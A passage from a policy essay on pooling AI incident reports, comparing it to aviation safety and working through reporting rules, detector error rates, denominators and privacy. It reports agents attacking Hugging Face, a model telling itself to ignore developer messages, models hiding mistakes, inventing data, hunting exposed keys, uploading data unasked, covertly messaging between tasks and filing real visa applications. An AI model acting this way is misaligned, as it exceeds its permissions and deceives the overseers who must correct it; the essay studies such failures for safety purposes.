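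| AI Incident Database | anyone | editors, then the public | none | little needed, as most reports rely on published news |

The AI Incident Database is the easiest to use and the least informative about causes. Volunteers and staff group news stories and other submissions by event, and anyone can search them. But a developer's private failures seldom reach the news, and even thorough coverage rarely includes the agent's logs or written reasoning. NASA's public database also contains unverified accounts, but most come from people who were present at the event.

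### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed in March 2025 to share information on AI's most serious risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

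- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including help with biological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own

Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes related to safety or security, such as improving their tests or safeguards, or preparing for incidents. Airlines accept a similar restriction when they join ASIAS. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, though its brief doesn't mention any protection from regulators or lawsuits.

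The first two categories mostly concern what people do to AI models. The third could have covered the Hugging Face attack. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the agreement to warn the other members. An agent that hides a mistake from its user doesn't clearly fit any of the three. An airline might learn most from many small failures like this, but the Forum keeps its scope narrow so that the information reaches the teams who can use it.

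The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at its member companies, but its brief gives no examples or figures. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and to explore sharing with governments. It is less independent than MITRE because its own members supply the information, and in that respect it is more like IATA, the airlines' trade association.

The Forum's brief distinguishes sharing from reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information flows in several directions. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses, because a broad legal duty to report would overwhelm officials with minor reports. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report.

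GovAI disagrees about near misses and recommends requiring developers to report them. Both positions have precedents in aviation, where reporting is mostly voluntary in the United States and compulsory in Europe. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping any new duty narrow because they would have to comply with it, but a broad duty does risk overwhelming officials with reports.

### Testing a rival's models

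OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of sharing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of the questions but made more errors.

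This exercise showed that two direct competitors could test each other's models and publish unflattering results. Outsiders may notice problems that a developer's own tests miss. But the companies looked for bad behavior in artificial situations, which is closer to putting a rival's pilots in a simulator than to reading reports of their flights. Neither company got access to the other's incident records. The exercise also covered released models, but agents can misbehave during training and internal tests too.

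### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In late July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share security tools. On August 4 the alliance, which by then included more than 120 organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects.

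According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organization's system without authorization
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident regardless of intent, even if the AI system had apparently believed it was in a simulation. This rule fits cases where an agent leaves a test environment and reaches a real company.

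The draft sets a series of deadlines:

1. Tell affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
4. Report on the repairs within 90 days.

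Under these terms, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. If the four days had started on July 20, when OpenAI identified its agents, SAFE would have received a report by July 24. Members would also have to keep the agent's prompts, the log of its actions, and records of the permissions and credentials it had. SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and recommend ways to prevent them. Government agencies could observe but would have no control.

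The alliance modeled SAFE on NASA's ASRS. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness, the software that runs an agent and has access to everything it does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is a good one for the technical evidence, but ASRS relies on people's own accounts and doesn't cover accidents. SAFE would collect reports and technical records together and study serious breaches as well as near misses, combining work that aviation divides among NASA, MITRE and the NTSB.

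SAFE also lacks two features that make ASRS attractive to pilots. A pilot can report to NASA without asking her airline, but most of SAFE's members would be organizations, so an engineer who saw an agent misbehave would usually depend on her employer to report it. A pilot's report can also protect her from a penalty, while SAFE, according to Axios, has no formal legal protection for companies that come forward. SAFE's public account after 30 days goes further than anything ASRS requires of an airline.

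Near misses may be the best reason to have such an exchange. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there may be no flaw to patch. A company might never mention an agent that tried and failed to cross a boundary, but others running similar agents would want to know.

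### Which developers have joined

Most frontier developers remained outside the alliance in the fall. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on October 9 that the alliance's website did not list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI as members. Microsoft and Mistral, a French AI developer, were members. InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) also lists Amazon. Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members had therefore joined, but the two companies whose agents had caused the best-known incidents had not.

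Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked why OpenAI wasn't a member. He said that several big companies hadn't signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He didn't say whether OpenAI had applied.

Membership in the alliance also doesn't commit a company to SAFE's terms, because they still appear to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, was still inviting comments on SAFE in September. The alliance has remained active. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation became the alliance's steward in September and that the alliance's partners helped Nvidia develop a set of security tests released on December 1.

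### OpenAI's disclosure policy

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced its own procedure for disclosing misbehavior. Any employee can raise a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers decline to publish a case.

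OpenAI disclosed six cases that day, the earliest from October 2025:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its earlier work, including an instruction to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's exposed access keys online, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
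- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software store as a message board between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public site, although their instructions were to use only local files.

These cases are useful because they didn't have to involve injury or hacking for OpenAI to publish them. SAFE's list of incidents would cover only some of them. A model that hides its own mistakes during training may be showing a tendency that becomes dangerous when developers give it more responsibility, even though it hasn't broken into another organization and may not have exposed any confidential data.

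But OpenAI decides what to publish. An airline's ASAP committee includes a union representative and an FAA inspector, while OpenAI's reviewers and the leaders who hear appeals all work for the company. The policy also allows the most time for complex cases involving other companies, which are often the ones outsiders most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI can publish an initial notice earlier, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard.

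### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities:

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | since January 2026 | the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
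| New York, RAISE Act | from January 2027 | the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | duty since August 2025 | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
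2. a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, materializes and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the fourth could plausibly have covered the Hugging Face attack, and it has several conditions. GovAI reports that California officials said the attack didn't reach the threshold for mandatory reporting. With such a high threshold, the state will hear about disasters and a few alarming deceptions, but very few of the lesser incidents and precursors that airlines learn from.

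California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public-records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of them without identifying details. But a summary of a handful of serious events is unlikely to help a rival developer find the same faults in its own systems.

The EU's law defines a serious incident mainly by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, sets the reporting deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. EU officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

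OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But according to GovAI, the EU doesn't require outside investigations of such incidents or make developers routinely share what they learned with the industry. OpenAI's report therefore didn't necessarily warn other developers.

GovAI wants the laws to cover misbehavior during training, testing and internal use, and to specify which records developers must keep. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases, and ensure that developers fix the problems and share what they learned. It suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

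California may move partly in this direction. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on November 18 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. These proposals don't change what developers must report today.

### The White House process

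In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

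Anthropic had just disclosed an incident of its own. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Voluntary reporting worked in this case because Anthropic itself told the government, though some of the applications were about five months old by then.

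At its first official meeting on October 15, the White House's AI task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the meeting started a 120-day window for the group's work, which would end around mid-February 2027.

The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that members of a NIST consortium gave feedback on the document. The document uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directed federal agencies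 to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives the agencies' two main definitions. In an SI control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls. A control near miss stops short of that but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions an agent takes because an outsider tricked it with hidden instructions count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

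These definitions cover much more than California's. An agent that disregards an instruction to use only local files could cause a control incident even if nobody outside the company suffers damage. They also focus on what the agent did, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity report focuses on damage to a computer system. But the word "significant" leaves developers some room to decide that an action was too minor to report.

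The agencies advise a developer to notify anyone whose systems its agents compromised, meet its legal duties, and then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. They also recommend sharing lessons with other organizations involved in building and testing the model, and keeping enough records to reconstruct what happened. They don't set up a pool of reports that rival developers could learn from. National Law Review notes that the document doesn't address keeping a company's internal investigation out of court.

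By November the task force was considering more protection for companies that report. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg, says officials urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. This was a marked change from October's warning, but the source was an unnamed official, and the agencies would still have to act on the advice. CNA's account of the task force's November 12 meeting, based on a government statement, mentions legal relief only for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies.

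This protection is more important because the task force includes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over the safety of their products. AI developers could therefore face the same problem pilots faced before NASA took over their reports from the FAA. NIST sets standards and has no power to penalize developers, so it could do what NASA does if it withheld the reports from the enforcement agencies.

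Michael described progress on the national reporting standards at the November 12 meeting, but the government was still working on them. On December 3 officials met with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. CNA's summary of the White House statement gives no date for the reporting process.

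## Measuring AI misbehavior across companies

AI developers mostly use their existing channels to share accounts of single incidents. A pool like the airlines' would also need rates, so that a developer could tell whether its agents delete files or hide errors more often than its rivals' do. Developers would have to agree on what to record, what to divide the counts by, and how to allow for mistakes by the software that detects misbehavior. With so few companies in the pool, each could often work out the others' figures.

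### What a record would contain

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. A pool would probably contain mostly small failures like these.

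A pooled record of the deleted branches might look like this, with hypothetical details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event type | deleted data without authorization |
| Severity | two days of work lost, later recovered |
| Model | exact version, and the software that ran it |
| Task | tidying a code repository |
| Tools | command line, code-hosting account |
| Permissions | could delete any branch, needed to delete only one |
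| Detection method | an engineer noticed, the automated monitor did not |
| Outcome | engineer restored the branches from a backup |

Researchers have proposed much longer lists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that incident reports include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted activity log. The developer would keep the full log, including the user's prompts and the model's written reasoning, in case investigators asked for it.

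*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list the evidence needed when someone attacks an agent. It adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, its messages to other agents, and the chain of delegation from whoever first assigned the task. It also separates the tools an agent could have used from those it did use. In the example above, that distinction would show that the agent had more access than it needed, which the developer could fix without changing the model.

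The EU's code of practice calls for a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the repairs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers also have to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. This much reporting is reasonable for a disaster but far too much for each of thousands of deleted branches. A pool could collect the short record for every event and ask the developer to preserve the underlying log.

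Developers may not keep the log for long. Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. A developer that kept logs for only 30 days could not use them in October to reconstruct what its agent did in May.

### What counts as one event

Published schemes for classifying incidents sort them by different things. This is how four of them might treat the deleted branches:

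| Scheme | What it sorts by | Deleted branches |
|---|---|---|
| Harm framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | type of harm, and whether it has happened yet | perhaps a financial loss |
| MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy | who or what caused it, intent and timing | an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause | coding, language model, cause uncertain |
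| Ezell and colleagues' framework | the system, its circumstances and its errors | misunderstood instruction, excessive access |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that several classifications can coexist because they serve different purposes, but that inconsistent definitions of an incident are a bigger problem. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts only actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. If the engineer had restored the branches before anyone lost any work, the event could qualify for the database but not meet the OECD's definition. Companies pooling reports would therefore need to agree on a definition from the start, though analysts could reclassify the causes later.

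Members would also have to agree on how to count repeats. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database that described 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. Developers face the same problem with their own records. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which a model had written instructions to itself, and disclosed them as one case. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. The pool should record both the number of distinct failures and the number of tasks affected. Otherwise, a developer could improve its figures just by grouping events.

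### Choosing a denominator

A count of events means little unless the pool also knows how much work the agents did. The obvious measures are tasks, agent-hours and tool calls (each time an agent uses a program or service), and they can give contradictory results. Suppose two developers each record 100 events:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Agent-hours | 50,000 | 200,000 |
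| Tool calls | 5 million | 10 million |
| Events per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 10 |
| Events per 1,000 agent-hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| Events per million tool calls | 20 | 10 |

Developer B appears to have ten times as much misbehavior per task as Developer A, but a quarter as much per agent-hour and half as much per tool call, because its agents work on much longer tasks.

Agent-hours are probably the worst denominator, since faster chips would shorten the hours and raise the rate without any change in behavior. The number of tool calls depends on the software, because one agent may run 20 commands in a single call while another makes 20 calls. Tasks are easier to understand, but the pool would have to group them by type and length. Where possible, it should count only tasks in which the event could have happened. An agent that can't delete branches shouldn't lower the rate of deleted branches, just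 as a cruising aircraft doesn't lower the rate of fast approaches.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to measure incidents per unit of AI use from public data, as a guide for insurers. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so the ratio fell by more than 80 percent over the two years. They did not calculate an absolute rate because their sources measured such different things.

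The fall is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about misbehavior by agents. The incident index includes banned accounts, which mostly reflect what users did, and lawsuits, some of them about copyright. The size of the fall also depends on the data used. Publicly reported incidents fell by 91 percent relative to businesses' spending on AI models, while OpenAI's content moderation actions and reports fell by only about 12 percent relative to ChatGPT messages, over a single year. Trout and colleagues suspect that companies find more violations when they invest more in looking. A pool could replace these public figures with the developers' own counts, but those counts would still depend on how hard each developer looked.

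### How detectors distort the count

Developers run far too many agents for people to read every log, so they use detectors, often other AI models, to flag suspicious actions. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 in all. The detector catches 90 percent of these but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other tasks. It will flag 90 real cases and 9,999 innocent ones, so under 1 percent of its alarms are real. In general:

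**Share of alarms that are real = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the share of tasks with misbehavior, *s* is the share of those tasks that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of the other tasks that it flags by mistake. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to be about 0.009 percent.

Suppose a rival's agents behave identically, but its detector has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The rival will report about twice as many alarms, so it would look twice as bad if the pool counted alarms.

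Real detectors can differ by more than that. Anthropic has a feature called auto mode that sends each of its coding agent's tool calls through a detector, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, gives the error rates from Anthropic's own evaluation. The first stage of the detector wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of tool calls in real traffic and missed 6.6 percent of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The full system cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but missed 17 percent. The table applies these rates to the hypothetical case, using a million tasks for the first two detectors and a million tool calls for Anthropic's:

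| Detector | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Hypothetical rival | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, first stage | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, full system | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

The first stage would raise about 20 times as many alarms as the full system for exactly the same behavior.

The miss rate is also uncertain. The 17 percent came from 52 examples, so the true figure for similar actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent, and it could be much higher for other kinds of actions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which the same feature missed 81 percent of unauthorized actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 percent of authorized ones. The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, which made the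 boundary hard to judge. But the difference shows that a single error rate submitted to the pool wouldn't hold for every kind of work.

A statistician could try to subtract the expected false alarms from the total, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would greatly change the result. If the first hypothetical developer believed its rate was 1 percent when it was really 1.01 percent, it would estimate 212 cases of misbehavior instead of 100. People therefore have to check the alarms before they are counted in the pooled data. At five minutes each, checking the 10,089 alarms in this example would take about 840 hours.

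Reviewers who check only flagged tasks won't find the cases the detector missed. Ten real cases would remain among about 990,000 unflagged tasks, so reviewers would have to read roughly 99,000 of them to find one. A developer can more easily estimate the miss rate by planting known cases, though these may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Reports from people also help find missed cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

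Two figures published in 2026 show how easily a comparison between companies could mislead. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of work sessions by its own coding agents over five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations, or at most 1 in 20,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10 percent of the team's sessions. That rate is at least 2,000 times higher, but it counts sessions with blocks rather than conversations with alerts.

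The results from OpenAI's monitor and Anthropic's detector can't be meaningfully compared. OpenAI's monitor looked for signs of misalignment after the fact, and many of its alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. Anthropic's detector checks every tool call and blocks any that look risky. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent per call, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one block even if the agent did nothing wrong.

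### Why flight data are easier to compare

Airlines had trouble comparing their data, even though 150 knots means the same speed at every airline. AI developers have no such common unit, and their models, tools and logs all differ. If one developer saves its models' written reasoning and another saves only their actions, the first is more likely to find an agent that planned to hide an error. Whether an action is unauthorized also depends on the user's instructions and permissions, so deleting a code branch might be a serious failure for one customer but what another asked for.

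Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft for decades, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about three months apart in 2025. If the measured rate of misbehavior falls after a release, the new model may behave better, customers may be giving it different work, or the developer may have changed its detector. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with planted attacks. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses, the miss rate on a separate set of attacks fell from 12 percent to 7. A change like that would produce about 6 percent more correct alarms even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

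Developers can correct for a new detector by running it on old logs, much as airlines can test old recordings against a new limit. But old logs can't show what a new model would have done, so to compare it with the old model, the developer would have to give both the same tasks. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating detectors after major changes and recording the decision. The record would at least show the pool's members where a trend breaks.

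A model may also behave differently when it believes it is being tested. It might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it mistakes a real system for a simulation. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-5 predicted 10 percent of the time that it was being evaluated, and GPT-5.1 did so 4 percent of the time. The rates were lower in tests based on real use. If GPT-5 had behaved perfectly whenever it made that prediction, and as usual otherwise, the standard tests would have understated its misbehavior by only about a tenth. The error could be larger if models recognize tests without saying so, or are best at recognizing tests for serious misbehavior. The pool should therefore keep tests separate from ordinary work and give each its own denominator.

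### Hiding each company's figures

A total from 40 airlines reveals little about any one of them, but only six developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose two developers pool their counts of an event, and the pool publishes the total, 30. The developer that contributed 12 can subtract its own count and learn that its rival had 18. If the pool also publishes the total number of tasks, that developer can work out its rival's rate too. Removing the companies' names doesn't prevent this.

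The pool could publish a total only if a minimum number of companies contributed. With three contributors, each could learn only the sum of the other two, but any two could combine their figures to work out the third's. A minimum of five would be safer, along with a ban on publishing any total if more than half of it came from one company. The published totals would still be exact, but many would be missing. For example, if only two developers had agents that made payments, the pool could publish nothing about payments.

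It might have to hide other figures too. If it published a total of 50 events and two of its three categories, with 20 and 18 events, anyone could calculate that the third had 12. A dishonest company could also enroll four subsidiaries and subtract their figures from a five-contributor total to learn the fifth contributor's. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of a related attack, in which someone submits crafted reports and combines them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident.

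To make companies harder to identify, one recommendation is to use broad categories, each with enough reports, and to avoid free text in standardized reports. But leaving out free text would remove the explanations that make pilots' reports so useful. The model's name is an even bigger problem, because investigators need the exact version, which immediately identifies the developer.

A trusted third party could collect model names and full accounts and keep them confidential. It could check that companies had applied the same definitions, remove duplicates and tell each developer privately how it compared with the rest. Its own analysis would lose no accuracy. But every developer would have to trust it with sensitive records, and rivals could still subtract their own figures from any total it published to learn about the others' figures.

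Secure aggregation lets the companies calculate a total without showing their individual figures to anyone, even a third party. Suppose developers A, B and C have 12, 18 and 7 events. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one developer adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Developer | Events | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
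| A | 12 | | +40 | +15 | 67 |
| B | 18 | −40 | | +22 | 0 |
| C | 7 | −15 | −22 | | −30 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the sum of 67, 0 and −30 is the true total, 37. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so the number each company sends reveals nothing about its count. The total is exact, but nobody can check the counts behind it. If B had counted false alarms as real events, the total would be wrong and the others couldn't tell why. With only two developers, each could still subtract its own count from the total to get the other's.

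The pool could also add random noise to each total. Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for this, one common method gives:

**Average error = largest possible contribution ÷ ε**

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, any published result is at most about 2.7 times more or less likely with a company's data than without it. Suppose six developers report 120 events in total, and the pool caps each company's contribution at 50. The noise added for privacy would change the total by an average of 50 events, so the published figure could easily be 70 or 170. In a pool of 100 companies with 2,000 events, the same noise would average 2.5 percent of the total.

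The pool could add just enough noise to hide a single event, with an average error of about one. But a developer in a pool of two could still estimate its rival's count to within an event or two. Regular publication would also weaken the protection, because rivals could average out the noise over several quarters.

There are so few AI developers that adding enough noise to hide any one company's data would make most totals too inaccurate to use. The best compromise looks like a third party that publishes a total only when enough companies have contributed to it, although this rule would often leave out the rarest events.

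### What to pool first

The easiest data to pool would be the results of a common test of misbehavior detectors. Developers could agree on a set of invented agent logs, some containing known misbehavior, and run their own detectors on them. Each would report how many cases its detector missed and how many false alarms it raised. The test would involve no customer data and would help members interpret one another's later counts of misbehavior. The third party should keep some of the logs secret so that developers can't tune their detectors to them.

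Developers could also share confirmed security incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's system. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, AI Incident Database founder McGregor (2026) advises governments to begin with AI security incidents because they already have established ways of sharing security data. Such incidents are too rare to calculate useful rates, but a description of how an agent got out of its test environment could still help other developers.

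The first rates should cover events that software can identify by a fixed rule, as it does when flight data show that a plane exceeded a set limit. Examples include an agent trying to reach a blocked network address, using a password or access key that nobody gave it, or deleting files outside its assigned folder. The denominator would be the number of tasks in which the agent had the relevant access. Developers would still need to agree on exact rules and check that their logs recorded the same actions, but they wouldn't need another AI model to judge the agent's intentions.

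Companies also have complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These could reveal problems that no rule covers, but as with pilots' reports, the numbers would depend on how many people bothered to complain.

Developers should leave deception and hidden errors until later, although these may be what safety researchers most want to measure. Identifying them requires judging what the agent knew and why it acted, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. Until developers can make those judgments consistently, they could pool descriptions of such cases, as NASA does with pilots' reports, without calculating a rate.

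## Whether AI developers would have reason to join

A pool of data on AI misbehavior would be of little use without the leading developers, who have the least to learn from it. A leading developer would probably share accounts of break-ins by its agents if the law protected developers that shared them, or already required it to report them. It has much less reason to share data on how reliably its agents do ordinary work.

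### The developer's calculation

A developer that considers only its own interests should join if:

**V + S > E + A + L**

- *V* is the value of what it learns from rivals' data
- *S* is its own share of the industry-wide harm that its joining would prevent
- *E* is the cost of exposure, such as losing customers who hear about its failures
- *A* is the advantage it loses when rivals learn from its data
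- *L* is the legal risk, from both regulators and lawsuits

AI developers have much the same worries as airlines. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that insurers can use incident data to estimate risks, so one benefit of sharing may be cheaper insurance.

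These invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, are for a market leader and a smaller follower:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| V, rivals' data | 10 | 30 |
| S, share of avoided harm | 25 | 10 |
| E, exposure | 15 | 10 |
| A, lost advantage | 20 | 5 |
| L, legal risk | 20 | 10 |
| **Net value of joining** | **−20** | **+15** |

The leading AI developer sells the most, so it loses the most when customers stop trusting AI agents in general. But it also has more for rivals to copy and more customers to lose, so it does not join a data-sharing program.

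The follower may then stay out too. Suppose without the leader's data, the value of the pool to the follower falls from 30 to 10, and its share of the avoided harm falls from 10 to 5. Its benefits then total 15 and no longer cover its costs of 25. A single refusal can stop the pool from forming, even if every other developer would have liked to join. The leader also has no reason to consider the losses its refusal causes others. If the leader's $25 million share is a quarter of the harm its joining would prevent, others lose the remaining $75 million.

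The law can change the result, and so can the choice of data:

| Conditions | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No protection and no duty to report | −20 | +15 |
| Immunity that removes 80% of the legal risk | −4 | +23 |
| The same immunity, and a pool without reliability data | +9 | +15 |
| A duty to report the same incidents to the government | +8 | +31 |
| Joining triggers a new reporting duty | −30 | +5 |

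Immunity alone isn't enough for this leader, because it would still give away its advantage. The third row assumes that omitting reliability data reduces that loss from 20 to 5 for the leader and from 5 to 1 for the follower. Omitting the data also makes the pool less informative, so *V* falls to 8 for the leader and 18 for the follower.

The fourth row assumes that a developer required to report to the government bears 80 percent of the exposure and legal risk whether or not it joins the pool, so only the other 20 percent counts against joining. The reporting duty would still cost the leader $28 million if it stayed out and a net $20 million if it joined. The leader would probably lobby against the law but join the pool once it passed.

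The last row shows the case where joining triggers a new reporting duty, as the Forum fears. In this example, the duty adds 10 to the legal risk, which gives the leader even less reason to join.

*V* includes only what a company couldn't get without joining. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports that would use such benefits as an incentive. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data, but a company would lose that privilege if it didn't let other contributors see a redacted version of its own report.

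### Reliability and misbehavior

Reliability helps sell AI agents. A customer choosing between two coding agents will prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes, so a developer that has found a way to prevent mistakes profits from keeping the method secret. Airlines seldom have this reason to withhold safety data, but Boeing had a similar reason to play down MCAS on the 737 MAX.

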